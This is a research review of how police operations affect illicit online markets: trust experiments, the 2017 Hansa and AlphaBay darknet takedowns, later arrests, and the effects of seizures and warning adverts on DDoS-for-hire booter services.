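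False ratings may have mattered more here because the reshuffling kept buyers from returning to a seller they knew, so they had to rely more on public ratings. If so, false ratings on a real market should affect newcomers and one-time buyers more than regular customers. But the two experiments also differed in participants, prices and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The pilot was unlikely to show whether distrust makes people stop buying. Buyers received 50 tokens each round but lost them all if they bought nothing. Someone who paid 20 tokens for a good that never arrived still had 30 left, so even a buyer who expected to be cheated had a reason to buy. Buyers bought something about 99 percent of the time in every condition.

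The price differences may also be less certain than they look. Sebagh analysed 2,760 price offers as if they were independent, although 92 sellers made 30 offers each, and sellers in the same session could influence one another. Gallo and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by treating each group as a single observation.

Sebagh measured trust more directly with a game, played before and after the trading, in which participants decided how much to entrust to a stranger. Participants entrusted slightly less after the trading in both the disrupted and the undisturbed sessions. Sebagh could not match each participant's results from before and after, and so could not test whether either kind of interference had reduced trust.

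### How far the results apply to real markets

Volunteers in both experiments risked losing a small amount of money on a bad purchase, but they did not risk arrest. The experiments therefore tested only the fear of dishonest sellers, not the fear of police or of a market's operators. Offenders who are used to losses might also react less strongly than volunteers who are new to the game.

Buyers in the experiments had no rival market to move to, so the 18 percent drop in sales was a drop in total trade. On the dark web, some of those who stopped buying would probably buy elsewhere. Sellers in the experiments also could not leave the market or escape a bad rating by taking a new name. There was no escrow either, which would shift some of the loss from buyers to sellers.

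The rate of interference was high. Police would struggle to intercept a fifth of all parcels from a drug market, though banks might manage to cancel a fifth of the stolen cards a seller offers. Sebagh based the 15 percent rate on an estimate that 83 to 88 percent of sellers on markets such as Hansa actually sent their orders, not on what police could realistically achieve. If that estimate is right, real markets can survive substantial non-delivery, and police would have to add to losses that buyers already expect.

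The interference also continued until the end of both experiments, so they provide no evidence on how quickly trust recovers after an attack stops.

Telling participants about the interference may have weakened its effect. They knew that an honest seller's delivery could fail, which gave them a reason to forgive the seller. Real buyers who did not know about a police operation might blame the seller more.

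Dropouts may also have skewed the results of the trading experiment run by Gallo and colleagues. Of the 791 people who entered, the results include only the 392 in groups where everyone finished. The remaining participants had similar backgrounds in all four conditions, but those who quit may have reacted to losses differently from those who stayed.

The finding on ratings is the hardest to apply to police work, because police would have no reason to post random ratings, some of which would help dishonest sellers. Gallo and colleagues suggest posting false written reviews or lowering the ratings of only the best-rated sellers, which might be cheaper and more damaging. Neither experiment tested these methods. Sebagh cites the argument that a theory that fails in a simple laboratory market is unlikely to succeed in a complex real one. That counts against random false ratings but doesn't settle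 whether targeted ones would work.

Even successful sabotage of ratings might not reduce sales. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* fits an economic model to real market data. The model implies that less accurate ratings can increase the number of sales, because poor sellers stay in business longer. Prices would fall, and good sellers would earn less.

### Should police keep a market open to spoil it?

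Gallo and colleagues ask whether police should let an illegal market continue so that they can disrupt it. The question seems easy when closing the market would work best, but it is harder when sabotage would prevent more harm overall, because police would be tolerating the crimes that still succeed. In the delivery condition, about four out of five goods that sellers had made still reached their buyers.

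This matters more for some goods than for others. When a bank cancels a stolen card after its sale, it protects the cardholder and frustrates the buyer. But Sebagh warns that a drug market with low prices and low quality might harm users more than one that works well. Low prices could attract more buyers, at least for a while, and worse products could be more dangerous.

The growth of the largest seller creates a similar difficulty, because that seller may become more powerful as well as easier to watch. Gallo and colleagues add that police might decide to let less harmful goods stay on sale.

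## Police control of the Hansa drug market: evidence from sales records and user posts

In the summer of 2017, police closed two darknet drug markets within about two weeks. The FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest, but did not announce it at first. Dutch police had taken over a smaller rival, Hansa, and ran it secretly for about a month before announcing the operation. Because the closures came close together, researchers can compare a takedown with a covert takeover among many of the same buyers and sellers. The takeover seems to have damaged trust more than the takedown did. But most users who discussed their plans in public said they would keep trading, and none of the main studies of the operation shows that it reduced total drug sales.

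### What the police did

The Dutch investigation began with a tip about the location of Hansa's server. According to *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018), the investigation took about a year and led to the arrest of the market's administrators in Germany. The police then copied the servers in Lithuania and ran the site themselves without users noticing.

AlphaBay went offline in early July. US Attorney General Jeff Sessions later said it had more than 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers. On 5 July, police in Thailand arrested Alexandre Cazes, its alleged administrator, who died in custody soon afterwards. The FBI had announced earlier takedowns promptly but stayed silent about this one. Bradley and Stringhini explain in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* that the FBI hoped users would suspect an exit scam.

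Bradley and Stringhini studied posts on two Reddit boards where people talked about darknet markets. Nearly half of the comments that offered a theory about why AlphaBay had gone offline blamed an exit scam, and police action was the second most common explanation. People who doubted the exit scam theory pointed out that AlphaBay had not blocked withdrawals beforehand.

Users who needed a new market recommended Hansa more than any other. They liked its "multisig" payments, which need approval from more than one party, because they thought this would stop the operators from stealing the money. So many people tried to join that Hansa stopped accepting new accounts for a while.

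Hansa offered to encrypt buyers' messages, including their postal addresses. According to Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts*, the police also altered the site so that they could read each message before the seller received it. Only buyers who encrypted their own messages were protected. *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) reports that the police collected about 10,000 postal addresses while the market handled around 1,000 transactions a day. At that rate, the market would have handled some 27,000 transactions over the 27 days of police control. Most were presumably drug sales that the police allowed to go ahead, which raises legal and ethical questions.

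On 18 July, Hansa banned the sale of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. About half of the Reddit comments on the ban called it hypocritical or contrary to the markets' libertarian principles. Other commenters welcomed it, partly because they thought it would make the police less likely to close Hansa.

On 20 July, the Dutch police and the FBI announced the operations against AlphaBay and Hansa together. The Dutch police closed Hansa and told its users that the police had been running it. Most writers call both operations Operation Bayonet, but Afilipoaie and Shortis use that name only for the AlphaBay operation and call the Hansa one Operation GraveSac.

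### What happened to the value of a good rating

Chua (2021) looked for the effects on Dream Market, which stayed open and became the leading market after the closures. The study measured trust by the return on reputation, because the best-rated sellers' revenue lead over other sellers should grow when buyers become suspicious of strangers.

The timing allows Chua to separate the effects of the two operations. Any loss of trust caused by AlphaBay's disappearance should have appeared on Dream Market from early July, while an effect of the Hansa takeover could appear only after 20 July, because nobody outside the police knew about it until then. Chua found that the Hansa takeover eroded trust but the AlphaBay takedown did not. The revenue gap between five-star and four-star sellers grew by 32.5 percentage points.

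If five-star sellers had previously earned 20 percent more than four-star sellers, for example, they would now earn 52.5 percent more. The gap could widen this much even if buyers spent the same total amount. If two sellers' weekly revenues changed from $1,200 and $1,000 to $1,329 and $871, for instance, their combined revenue would still be $2,200. Chua's result is therefore evidence about whom buyers trusted, but it doesn't show how much they bought.

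It also suggests that buyers still believed the ratings, because the return on reputation should otherwise have fallen.

This interpretation rests on several assumptions, one of which is that the first period shows the effect of a plain takedown. Users did not know about the takedown for much of that period. News of Cazes's arrest reached the Reddit boards on 13 July, only a week before the Hansa announcement. The first period therefore mostly shows the effect of an unexplained disappearance, and a takedown that police announced on the first day might have had a different effect.

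The second period has a similar problem. On 20 July, users learned that police had run Hansa, but they also lost their second market in a matter of weeks and heard official confirmation of what had happened to the first. Some said they had lost money twice. These combined losses, rather than the police deception, may explain part of the change.

The mix of buyers on Dream Market was also changing. Newcomers with no regular supplier have to rely on ratings, so an influx of them could widen the revenue gap even if nobody had become more suspicious. AlphaBay's closure had already sent many people to Dream Market without widening the gap, which counts against this explanation. But some AlphaBay users went to Hansa first and would have reached Dream Market only after 20 July.

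Star ratings are also hard to interpret. On Silk Road, the first large darknet drug market, 97.8 percent of reviews gave four or five stars, according to an analysis by the computer scientist Nicolas Christin described in Nautilus. If Dream Market's buyers were as generous, a seller who averaged four stars had an unusually bad record. The comparison would then be between sellers with almost no complaints and sellers with quite a few, and buyers might have good reason to avoid the second group after any shock.

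The value of a rating also depends on what the seller offers. Taylor (2026), in *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox*, found that better ratings raised prices on AlphaBay for nearly all products, but by different amounts. If sellers arriving from the closed markets changed the mix of drugs on Dream Market, the average effect of ratings on prices could have changed too. A rating may also partly reflect other qualities of the seller. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, a study of eight markets between 2011 and 2023, found that feedback scores helped explain how long sellers lasted but were not the main predictors of their future income. Sellers who made money quickly at the start usually ended up the richest.

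Outsiders can rarely see sales on these markets, so they usually estimate them by counting reviews. Van Wegberg (2020), in *Outsourcing Cybercrime*, warns that this method undercounts sales, because not every buyer leaves a review, and that the error may differ between products. If frightened buyers stopped reviewing some kinds of seller more than others, estimated revenue could change even if sales did not.

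Of these objections, perhaps only the delayed arrival of buyers who had tried Hansa first explains well why the gap would widen after the Hansa announcement but not after AlphaBay vanished. The direction of Chua's result is more convincing than the exact figure.

It is less clear why the announcement would make buyers wary of *sellers*, since it exposed the operator of a market. Some Reddit users feared police could now get into accounts on other markets, in which case any seller might be an officer. This may have made buyers warier, but a high rating would be poor protection, because an officer who took over a seller's account would also take over its rating. Perhaps buyers who had just lost money and feared losing more became less willing to risk buying from a doubtful seller.

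### Sellers who moved and sellers who started over

Van Wegberg and Verburgh also studied Dream Market, but they followed the sellers. They had copied its forum daily since January 2014 and could see when each member had registered. In early 2017, about 20 people joined per day. From July, more than 60 joined per day, and as many as 180 on some days. Membership nearly doubled in nine months, from around 10,000 to almost 20,000.

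The researchers then traced all 220 sellers who registered between 1 July and 1 September. They used Grams, a search engine that linked sellers' accounts on different markets by username or by public encryption key. Sellers use the key to prove who they are when they move to another market, which lets them keep their reputation.

| Earlier market of Dream Market's new sellers | Share | Approximate number |
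|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% | 110 |
| AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% | 18 |
| Hansa only | 2% | 4 |
| No traceable history | 40% | 89 |

Sellers from AlphaBay began arriving on Dream Market as soon as AlphaBay closed. After Hansa closed, hardly any more sellers with a known Hansa account appeared there, while the number of sellers with no known history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these apparent newcomers were experienced sellers who had dropped their old names and encryption keys for fear that the police knew them. A few are known to have changed both, because they gave themselves away, for instance by registering the new key with an old email address.

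Starting over costs sellers income, as those who moved from Evolution to Agora found. Eschenbaum and Liebert calculate that sellers whom buyers recognised as good earned $1,650 more per week. If sellers from Hansa gave up their names and keys on purpose, they must have thought the risk of arrest was worse than the loss of income.

The numbers are too small to be conclusive, though. Only about four sellers came from Hansa alone, but Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer were likely to come. Some Hansa sellers may already have had accounts on Dream Market and would not count as new. Van Wegberg and Verburgh also don't report how many sellers without a history joined in an ordinary month, so it is hard to tell how many of the 89 had fled a closed market and how many were beginners who saw a chance to enter a market short of sellers.

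Among the 131 sellers with a known past, 66 percent had taken no visible precautions, 20 percent had changed their key, 8 percent their username, and 6 percent both. An earlier analysis was more favourable to the police. *Dark Web Solutions*, a factsheet from TNO, the Dutch research organisation where both authors worked, covered the first 195 new sellers. Citing the factsheet, The Next Web (2017) reported that 54 percent of the sellers who moved had changed neither name nor key, and called the operation a resounding success. The final analysis included more sellers, and the share who kept the same name and key was 12 percentage points higher.

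These figures describe only sellers who turned up on Dream Market, and the study followed sellers for only about six weeks after Hansa closed. A seller who retired, sold privately or waited until the autumn would be missing, so the study cannot show how many people the operation drove out of the trade.

### What users said they would do

Bradley and Stringhini compared the 2017 closures with Operation Hyperion in the autumn of 2016, when police from five English-speaking countries and some of their partners contacted suspected buyers and sellers by letter, by phone or in person. They arrested some people but mostly gave warnings. Swedish police claimed to have spoken to 3,000 suspects, and Dutch police set up a dark web site that publicly named users under investigation.

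Hyperion resembled influence policing, but it made little impression on Reddit. Comments on the two boards fell from 11,282 to 9,651 in the week of the operation. Many people who described a visit or letter seem not to have realised it was part of an international campaign. Several said the police knew only about their purchases from before 2014. Other users told them to calm down or joked that they should flee to Belize. Many concluded that the police lacked the means to do anything worse.

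The reaction to AlphaBay and Hansa was much larger. Comments rose from 17,829 to 27,803 in the week beginning 13 July, when users learned that police had closed AlphaBay. Before 13 July, over 60 percent of those who described consequences mentioned lost money, but afterwards only 13 percent did, and many more worried about what the police now knew. Some said that losing data was worse than losing cryptocurrency.

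Users also began to distrust markets that the police had not mentioned. Since Hansa had been the favourite refuge after AlphaBay, some reasoned that police had steered people there and that the next favourite, Dream Market, must be another trap. Others feared that Dream Market was about to run an exit scam, because it kept going offline. A covert takeover is supposed to spread distrust from one market to others in this way, and the distrust made it harder for users to agree on where to go next.

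Few people said they would stop trading, however. In the first twelve days of July, users posted 132 comments about whether to keep trading. Two commenters planned to leave for good and seven planned to take a break, about 7 percent in all. After 13 July, the share who intended to stop rose to roughly 15 percent. Some of those who meant to continue said they would make only small purchases, directly from sellers they already trusted, a response known as restrictive deterrence.

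Many users also told themselves that careful people were safe. They blamed those who had left money on the site or relied on its encryption, and advised others to encrypt their own messages. Some wanted future markets to drop automatic encryption and to spread their operations over many computers, so that police would have no single server to seize. Hyperion also reassured users, who reasoned that police had needed years to follow up earlier seizures and then only issued warnings, so they would probably do the same with the Hansa data.

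Reddit posts are weak evidence of what people do. Bradley and Stringhini could not verify that the posters used darknet markets, and many posts were missing or deleted. The 15 percent figure could be too low if frightened users stopped posting, or too high if some who said they were leaving soon returned. People who reported a bad effect on the community also faced accusations of spreading panic, so users were under some pressure to sound unconcerned.

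### Compared with earlier and later takedowns

Takedowns before Hansa had a poor record of reducing darknet trade. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite research from Carnegie Mellon University that found total darknet trade grew after police closed Silk Road in 2013 and again after they closed its successor, Silk Road 2.0, in 2014. The sociologist Isak Ladegaard linked the increase to media coverage of the closures. Buyers may learn about the risk from such coverage, but people who had never heard of these markets also learn that they exist.

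In Operation Onymous, police from 17 countries shut down the markets Silk Road 2.0, Hydra and Cloud 9. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, evaluated Onymous as a crackdown, meaning an intensive, widely advertised police operation that makes punishment more certain or more severe. They note that police favour crackdowns despite limited evidence for them. Bradley and Stringhini list this evaluation among several studies, most of which conclude that the trade returned to its former size after police action.

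A takedown two years after Hansa shows how quickly the trade can recover. In May 2019, German police closed Wall Street Market, which had 5,400 sellers, and other agencies took down DeepDotWeb, a site with news and reviews of darknet markets. Dream Market had closed a few weeks earlier for unclear reasons. VICE reported that after just seven weeks the whole trade was running as it had before. This is a journalist's assessment rather than a measurement of sales, but the attack was unusually broad and hit several parts of the system at once.

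Van Wegberg and Verburgh tracked new sellers for less than seven weeks after the Hansa operation, and the Reddit analysis ended eleven days after the announcement, so neither study can show whether the operation had a more lasting effect than Onymous or the Wall Street Market takedown. In 2020, van Wegberg still judged that criminal investigations had so far been relatively ineffective at reducing total sales on these markets. The Dutch police helped fund that research, which makes its sceptical conclusion somewhat more persuasive.

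Distrust may have lasted longer than any loss of trade. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* describes a later report by the security company Trend Micro, which found widespread worry among users that police were watching the markets or that administrators would steal their money. But those worries followed many closures, including Evolution's exit scam, so the Hansa operation explains only part of the distrust. Users had also begun to rebuild trust. A new site, DarkNet Trust, offered to verify sellers, much as Akerlof's theory would predict.

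### Did trust fall, or did trade?

The different kinds of evidence about AlphaBay are consistent. After it disappeared, its sellers moved to Dream Market, mostly under their old names. Reddit users discussed where to go next far more than whether to stop, and the benefit sellers got from a good reputation did not rise. People seem to have treated the disappearance as an ordinary setback of buying drugs online.

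The studies also agree that Hansa was different, but each detects a different kind of distrust. Chua's measure concerns buyers' trust in sellers. The Reddit users mostly feared the police and the operators of other markets. Sellers who abandoned their usernames were hiding from the police. These effects could strengthen one another. If reputable sellers return under new names, buyers face more sellers they cannot judge, and the few sellers who keep an excellent record become more valuable to them. That would help explain Chua's result even if no seller had become less honest.

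One study suggests that closing drug markets could make sellers more honest. *Scamming and the reputation of drug dealers on Darknet Markets* (2019) analysed every offer on Hansa on 18 March 2017, before the police took over. For three types of drug, it estimated that a randomly chosen seller would send the goods more than 83 percent of the time, and that closing the two leading markets would probably raise this figure by 2.7 to 9.7 percent. If so, sellers may have become more reliable while buyers were growing more suspicious of them. However, this was a prediction, and nobody checked it against deliveries after July 2017.

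The greatest conflict in the evidence is that users worried about traps, yet Dream Market grew quickly and most of them said they would carry on. That growth is weak evidence about total trade, because Dream Market's forum gained only about 10,000 members in nine months, while AlphaBay reportedly had 200,000 buyers. Many of the others may have moved to smaller markets or private deals, joined Dream Market without registering on its forum, or stopped. The best way to find out would be to count sales across all markets for several months before and after 20 July, ideally with some allowance for private sales.

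### Can arrests years later renew the fear?

Police can arrest people long after a market has closed, which can prove wrong the users who assumed that nothing would come of the Hansa data seizure. Europol announced Operation TorNado on 12 November 2026. Police in 14 countries had arrested 354 buyers and sellers between May 2025 and October 2026, according to *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026). Some had traded on markets that were already offline: Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door. Police also pursued users of forums, encrypted messaging services and shops run by a single seller.

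The United States made 132 of the arrests, the UK 59, Hungary 45 and Germany 41. Finland arrested one person but questioned 159. US and European police seized more than 5.7 tonnes of drugs, 209 firearms and over €210 million in cash and cryptocurrency.

Late arrests could deter people in a way that a takedown cannot. A buyer who hears nothing for a few months after a takedown may decide that the danger has passed. If police sometimes make arrests a year or more later, that buyer has less reason to feel safe, and moving to a new market does not erase the old market's records. Hansa's users had worried about this.

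The risk to any one person still looks low. If all 354 people arrested had used a single market with as many users as AlphaBay, they would have made up about one in 680 of its users. The risk must be much lower for small buyers and higher for large sellers, whom police have more reason to pursue. Many Reddit users in 2017 already believed that police would ignore people who bought only for themselves, and a total that combines buyers and sellers gives them little reason to change their minds. Finland's 159 interrogations might worry these buyers more, if they hear about them.

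Delay also weakens the message. Someone arrested for purchases on a market that closed long ago may have since stopped buying, as some of Hyperion's targets apparently had. People who are still buying may see the arrests as punishment for old mistakes they believe they no longer make, such as failing to encrypt an address.

Europol has announced similar operations fairly regularly: DisrupTor in 2020, Dark Huntor in 2021, SpecTor in 2023 and RapTor in 2025. If each one renewed the fear, trade should dip after every announcement and then recover. TorNado's published results so far cover arrests, interrogations, searches and seizures, but not sales or how risky users think buying has become. Europol's 2026 threat assessment says that criminals move quickly to new platforms when a market closes, and that markets are splitting into sites that each specialise in one kind of crime. Trade might have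 grown even faster without the arrests, but nobody has yet compared activity on the surviving markets before and after the TorNado announcement.

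## DDoS-for-hire services: attack counts before and after police action

Outsiders cannot count a drug market's sales directly, so the Hansa studies could not show whether total trade fell. Booters sell denial-of-service attacks, called DDoS attacks when the traffic comes from many machines at once. These attacks are easier to count than drug sales because they leave traces on computers that belong to neither the booter nor the police. Researchers have used these traces to count attacks before and after several police operations. After two operations that closed many booters at once, attacks fell sharply for roughly six to ten weeks. Search adverts that warned would-be customers may have stopped attacks on British targets from growing for about half a year, but similar adverts in other countries had no consistent effect.

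### Counting attacks from outside

A month's access to a booter typically costs $10 to $20. Most customers are young, and most want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Many booters use a method called reflection. They send a small request to a badly configured server and forge the return address so that the server sends a much larger reply to the victim.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, runs about 100 sensors that pose as such servers. When a booter tries to use one, the sensor records the time and the victim's address. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted an attack whenever a sensor received more than five packets (small units of data) aimed at the same victim, with no 15-minute gap between packets. It treated anything smaller as a scan for usable servers.

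They also checked the sensors against the leaked records of Webstresser, a large booter that police closed in April 2018. The sensors had caught 97 percent of the Webstresser attacks that used three common methods, but only 33 percent of its attacks overall. If booters switch to a method that the sensors miss, the count falls without any reduction in harm.

Many booters advertise a running total of their attacks, which gives researchers a second source. Sellers might exaggerate, so Collier and colleagues checked for invented figures. They excluded a booter that often reported multiples of 1,000, and found that the weekly totals of the ten busiest booters varied much as real counts do. These totals agreed only moderately with the sensor counts (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but both fell sharply at the same times. Inflating a total doesn't affect the sensor counts,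 so a drop in both is better evidence of fewer attacks than a drop in either alone.

The sensors record the victim's location but not the attacker's. Researchers use the victim's country as a rough guide to the attacker's, because gaming services usually pair players from the same country.

### Removing trend and season

Between 2016 and 2019, attacks grew by about 1 percent a week. If an operation stopped this growth for ten weeks, a simple before-and-after comparison would show no effect, even though the weekly count would end almost 10 percent lower than it would have been without the operation. If police act at the start of a school term, the same comparison may show an effect where there was none, because attacks tend to rise during school holidays and fall afterwards.

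Interrupted time series analysis tries to deal with both problems. Researchers use years of weekly counts to estimate the steady growth and the usual level for each month. From these they predict each week's attacks, and then they measure how far the real count falls below the prediction after the police act. The model that Collier and colleagues used has roughly this form:

log(expected attacks) = starting level + growth × week + month + Easter + police action

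Easter has its own term because its date changes from year to year. The last term was −0.393 for the FBI's operation in December 2018. Since the equation uses logarithms, this multiplies the predicted count by *e*^−0.393, or about 0.68, a drop of 32 percent.

One weakness is that the researchers chose the police terms after looking at the attack data. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the predicted level, found five, and noted that all five closely matched the timing of police or court actions. Their timeline contains more than a dozen such actions, so some of the matches could be coincidence. A follow-up by much of the same team, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), found no consistent effect from sentencing booter operators. Two sentencings coincided with falls in attacks on Poland, France and Russia, but the cases were heard in other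 countries. The team thought those falls had another cause, such as large booters closing temporarily for their own reasons.

### Search adverts in Britain

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) ran Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared only to people in the UK aged 16 to 24 who searched for terms related to booters. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* introduced the term "influence policing" for this approach, which the NCA had adapted from programmes against radicalisation.

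Attacks on both British and American targets grew during 2017. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks on each country to 100 in June 2016. On that index, the slope for 2017 was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8 while the British slope fell to −0.1, almost flat. British attacks stayed level until August, then jumped and began to grow again.

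The researchers think that the adverts worked on newcomers. Someone who has just heard of booters will probably start with Google, while people who already use one have little reason to search. This fits the prediction that newcomers should react more strongly than regular customers. But most customers buy only a few attacks before losing interest, so booters constantly need new customers, and a campaign that kept most newcomers away should have made attacks fall. Attacks only levelled off, which suggests that about as many people started using booters as before, and that the adverts prevented only the increase.

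The campaign reached few people for such a large effect. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) reports that the adverts appeared about 12,700 times in January 2018 and drew 517 clicks. An NCA officer argued in an interview that people did not need to click, because seeing the agency's name above the search results showed them that the police were interested.

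Other police work in Britain could explain part of the result. On 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with the booter vDOS. Officers were also visiting young people at home to warn them. In April 2018, police arrested alleged administrators of Webstresser in Britain and elsewhere, and Europol said that 250 British Webstresser users would receive visits or warnings. The comparison with the United States rules out causes that affected both countries equally, but it cannot separate the effect of the adverts from that of other British police work.

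### Adverts in six countries

Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the British result held elsewhere. Dutch police ran two advert campaigns in 2021 and coordinated a third in six countries from December 2021 to March 2022. The researchers used the same Cambridge sensors, which recorded about two million attacks on those six countries and six others without adverts.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change in the number of attacks in each country that had adverts with the change over the same weeks in similar countries that had none. If attacks fall by 30 percent in the first country and by 10 percent in the others, only the extra fall counts as a possible effect of the adverts. The researchers left out the third Dutch campaign because it began soon after the second.

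| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January–April 2021 | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, August–December 2021 | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | No |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | No |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | No |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | No |

Two statistically significant results in opposite directions are weak evidence that the adverts had any effect. If the adverts did nothing, seven independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 30 percent of the time. The fall in Portugal is also less clear than it looks, because the week-by-week estimates there were mostly above the starting week's level.

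The study's margins of error are too wide to show that adverts are useless. The Norwegian figure, for instance, is compatible with anything from a fall of almost 40 percent to a rise of about 40 percent. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early because it decided the police had broken its advertising rules. Even a successful campaign would reach only some of the attackers. In records from one booter, 48 percent of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If the same share held everywhere, adverts that halved attacks by local people would cut the total by only about a quarter.

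The adverts also differed. All of the NCA's early adverts warned about the law, while some of the later ones appealed to social disapproval, for example by asking whether the reader wanted to spoil a game for friends. These social appeals drew the most clicks in the first Dutch campaign. But clicks don't measure deterrence, and a message that interests people may frighten them less. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British visits, alone or combined with the adverts, may explain the original finding. They also raise the possibility that the finding was not robust. With one apparent success and seven mixed results, adverts are cheap enough to be worth repeating, but police can't rely on them.

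### The seizures of December 2018

On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 domain names and arrested three booter operators. Only seven or eight of the domains belonged to separate, working booters. Even so, attacks stayed about 32 percent below the predicted level for ten weeks, with an uncertainty range of 27 to 37 percent.

Attacks on the United States fell by 49 percent, while those on France hardly changed, perhaps because France has a large French-language market of its own. The team's two publications give different figures for the fall in Britain, 27 and 41 percent. The fall was greatest in the United States, where the FBI has the most influence, which suggests a real effect rather than a coincidence. Another group studied internet traffic over a shorter period and found a smaller drop. Collier and colleagues suspect the difference arose because that group did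 not adjust for seasonal variation.

Seizing fifteen domains could cause so much disruption because most booters resell other sites' attack capacity. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* draws on interviews with nine booter providers, one of whom bought 70 percent of his capacity from other sites. A few server managers do the dull work of keeping the larger booters running. Several of them quit after the seizures, and one told the researchers that the risk was no longer worth it.

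When a supplier disappeared, its resellers could still take money but could no longer launch attacks, and their customers accused them of running a scam. To customers, this was much like the lost deliveries in the laboratory experiments. The seizures may have damaged trust in sellers, although the FBI had not set out to make booters look dishonest. Its agents said they wanted to destroy the operators' claim to be running a legal business.

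An earlier intervention had hurt the market without closing any booter. In October 2016, after a call from an FBI agent, the owner of Hack Forums removed the section where booters advertised. Attacks fell by 30 percent for 13 weeks. Customers had lost the main place to find and compare booters, and attempts to replace it failed. Booters moved to many small chat channels, each promoting one service.

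The 2018 seizures also concentrated the market. They closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the attacks that booters reported, just as the largest seller gained in the trading experiment. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name. From then on, the booters' own totals kept rising while the sensor counts stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were switching to botnets, which the sensors cannot detect. The sensor counts alone would overstate how long the operation's effect lasted.

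### Two waves of seizures, in 2022 and 2023

The next large operation combined almost every method that police had tried against booters. The FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police seized domains in December 2022 and again in May 2023. They also arrested operators, bought search adverts, posted on forums and chat channels, and set up decoy booters. Vu and colleagues, who had unusually good access, concluded that the effects were short-lived. Some of them had tested and ranked booters for the police every week, and the police redirected visitors from seized sites to a page that the researchers ran. Since they had helped to prepare the operation, their conclusion is hard to attribute to hostility towards it.

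| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters affected | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The first wave took about half of all working booters offline. Most of those that returned used a name very close to the old one, and some operators added days to customers' subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

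The booters in the second wave were harder to disrupt, so the table does not show that seizures had stopped working by May. Nine of the 11 had already lost a domain in the first wave and come back. Operators who were ready to give up had mostly done so by then, leaving the most determined and best prepared. Fewer of the domains in the second wave had been registered in the United States, where the FBI can seize them most easily.

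### Fewer visits, as many attacks

After the 80 to 90 percent drop in visits, the booters that returned after the first wave settled at around 5,000 visits a day in total. The second wave cut their traffic by a further 70 percent, but this time it recovered within two weeks.

Customers may have stayed away because they no longer trusted a site that police had seized, but many may not have found its new address. A major directory of booters closed after the first wave, and booters were disappearing from search results. About three quarters of the IP addresses that reached the researchers' page visited only one seized site, so most visitors may not have known where else to go. Visitors also took few precautions. Fewer than 3 percent of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's IP address, and none came through Tor. A little inconvenience could be enough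 to make such people lose interest in booters, whether or not they trusted the operator.

The 20 to 40 percent fall in attacks, by contrast, lasted about six weeks at most, and the Cambridge sensors then recorded more attacks than before the fall. Attacks can recover even when seized booters lose most of their visitors, partly because their competitors remain. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves. Neither grew much faster than before, and most of the recovery came from new, smaller booters.

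Visitors also differ in how much harm they do. For example, a hypothetical booter might have 1,000 customers, of whom 900 launch one attack a week and 100 launch 50 each, for a weekly total of 5,900. If all the light users leave, the booter loses 90 percent of its customers but only 15 percent of its attacks. Some heavy users never open the website, because their own software sends orders to the booter automatically. In the spring of 2023, one such customer accounted for most of a surge of around 500 orders a day to a booter that police had seized months earlier. The customer apparently had not noticed that the orders no longer produced attacks.

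Deterring light users might still be worthwhile, because police and researchers see booters as an entry point to more serious cybercrime. A market with few beginners may have fewer skilled offenders later, but the attack counts cannot show whether that happened.

### Was it the seizures or Christmas?

Police timed both large operations for mid-December because they expected attacks to rise when young people are at home playing games. But attacks often fall around Christmas, so a drop in the weeks after a December seizure may be partly seasonal.

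Vu and colleagues examined this by estimating the change over the same weeks a year earlier, when there had been no comparable operation. They used four sources: the Cambridge sensors, a second set of sensors called AmpPot, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the booters' own totals. The percentages below are converted from their published estimates in the same way as the 32 percent figure for 2018. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. UDP and TCP are two common ways of sending data online. Reflection attacks use UDP, and many other attacks use TCP.

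| Source | After December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021 | After May 2023 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge sensors (UDP) | −39%* | −37%* | +27% |
| AmpPot sensors (UDP) | −43%* | +24% | −33% |
| Netscout alerts, UDP | −16%* | −18%* | +3% |
| Netscout alerts, TCP | −1% | −20%* | +3% |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | −9% | 0% |

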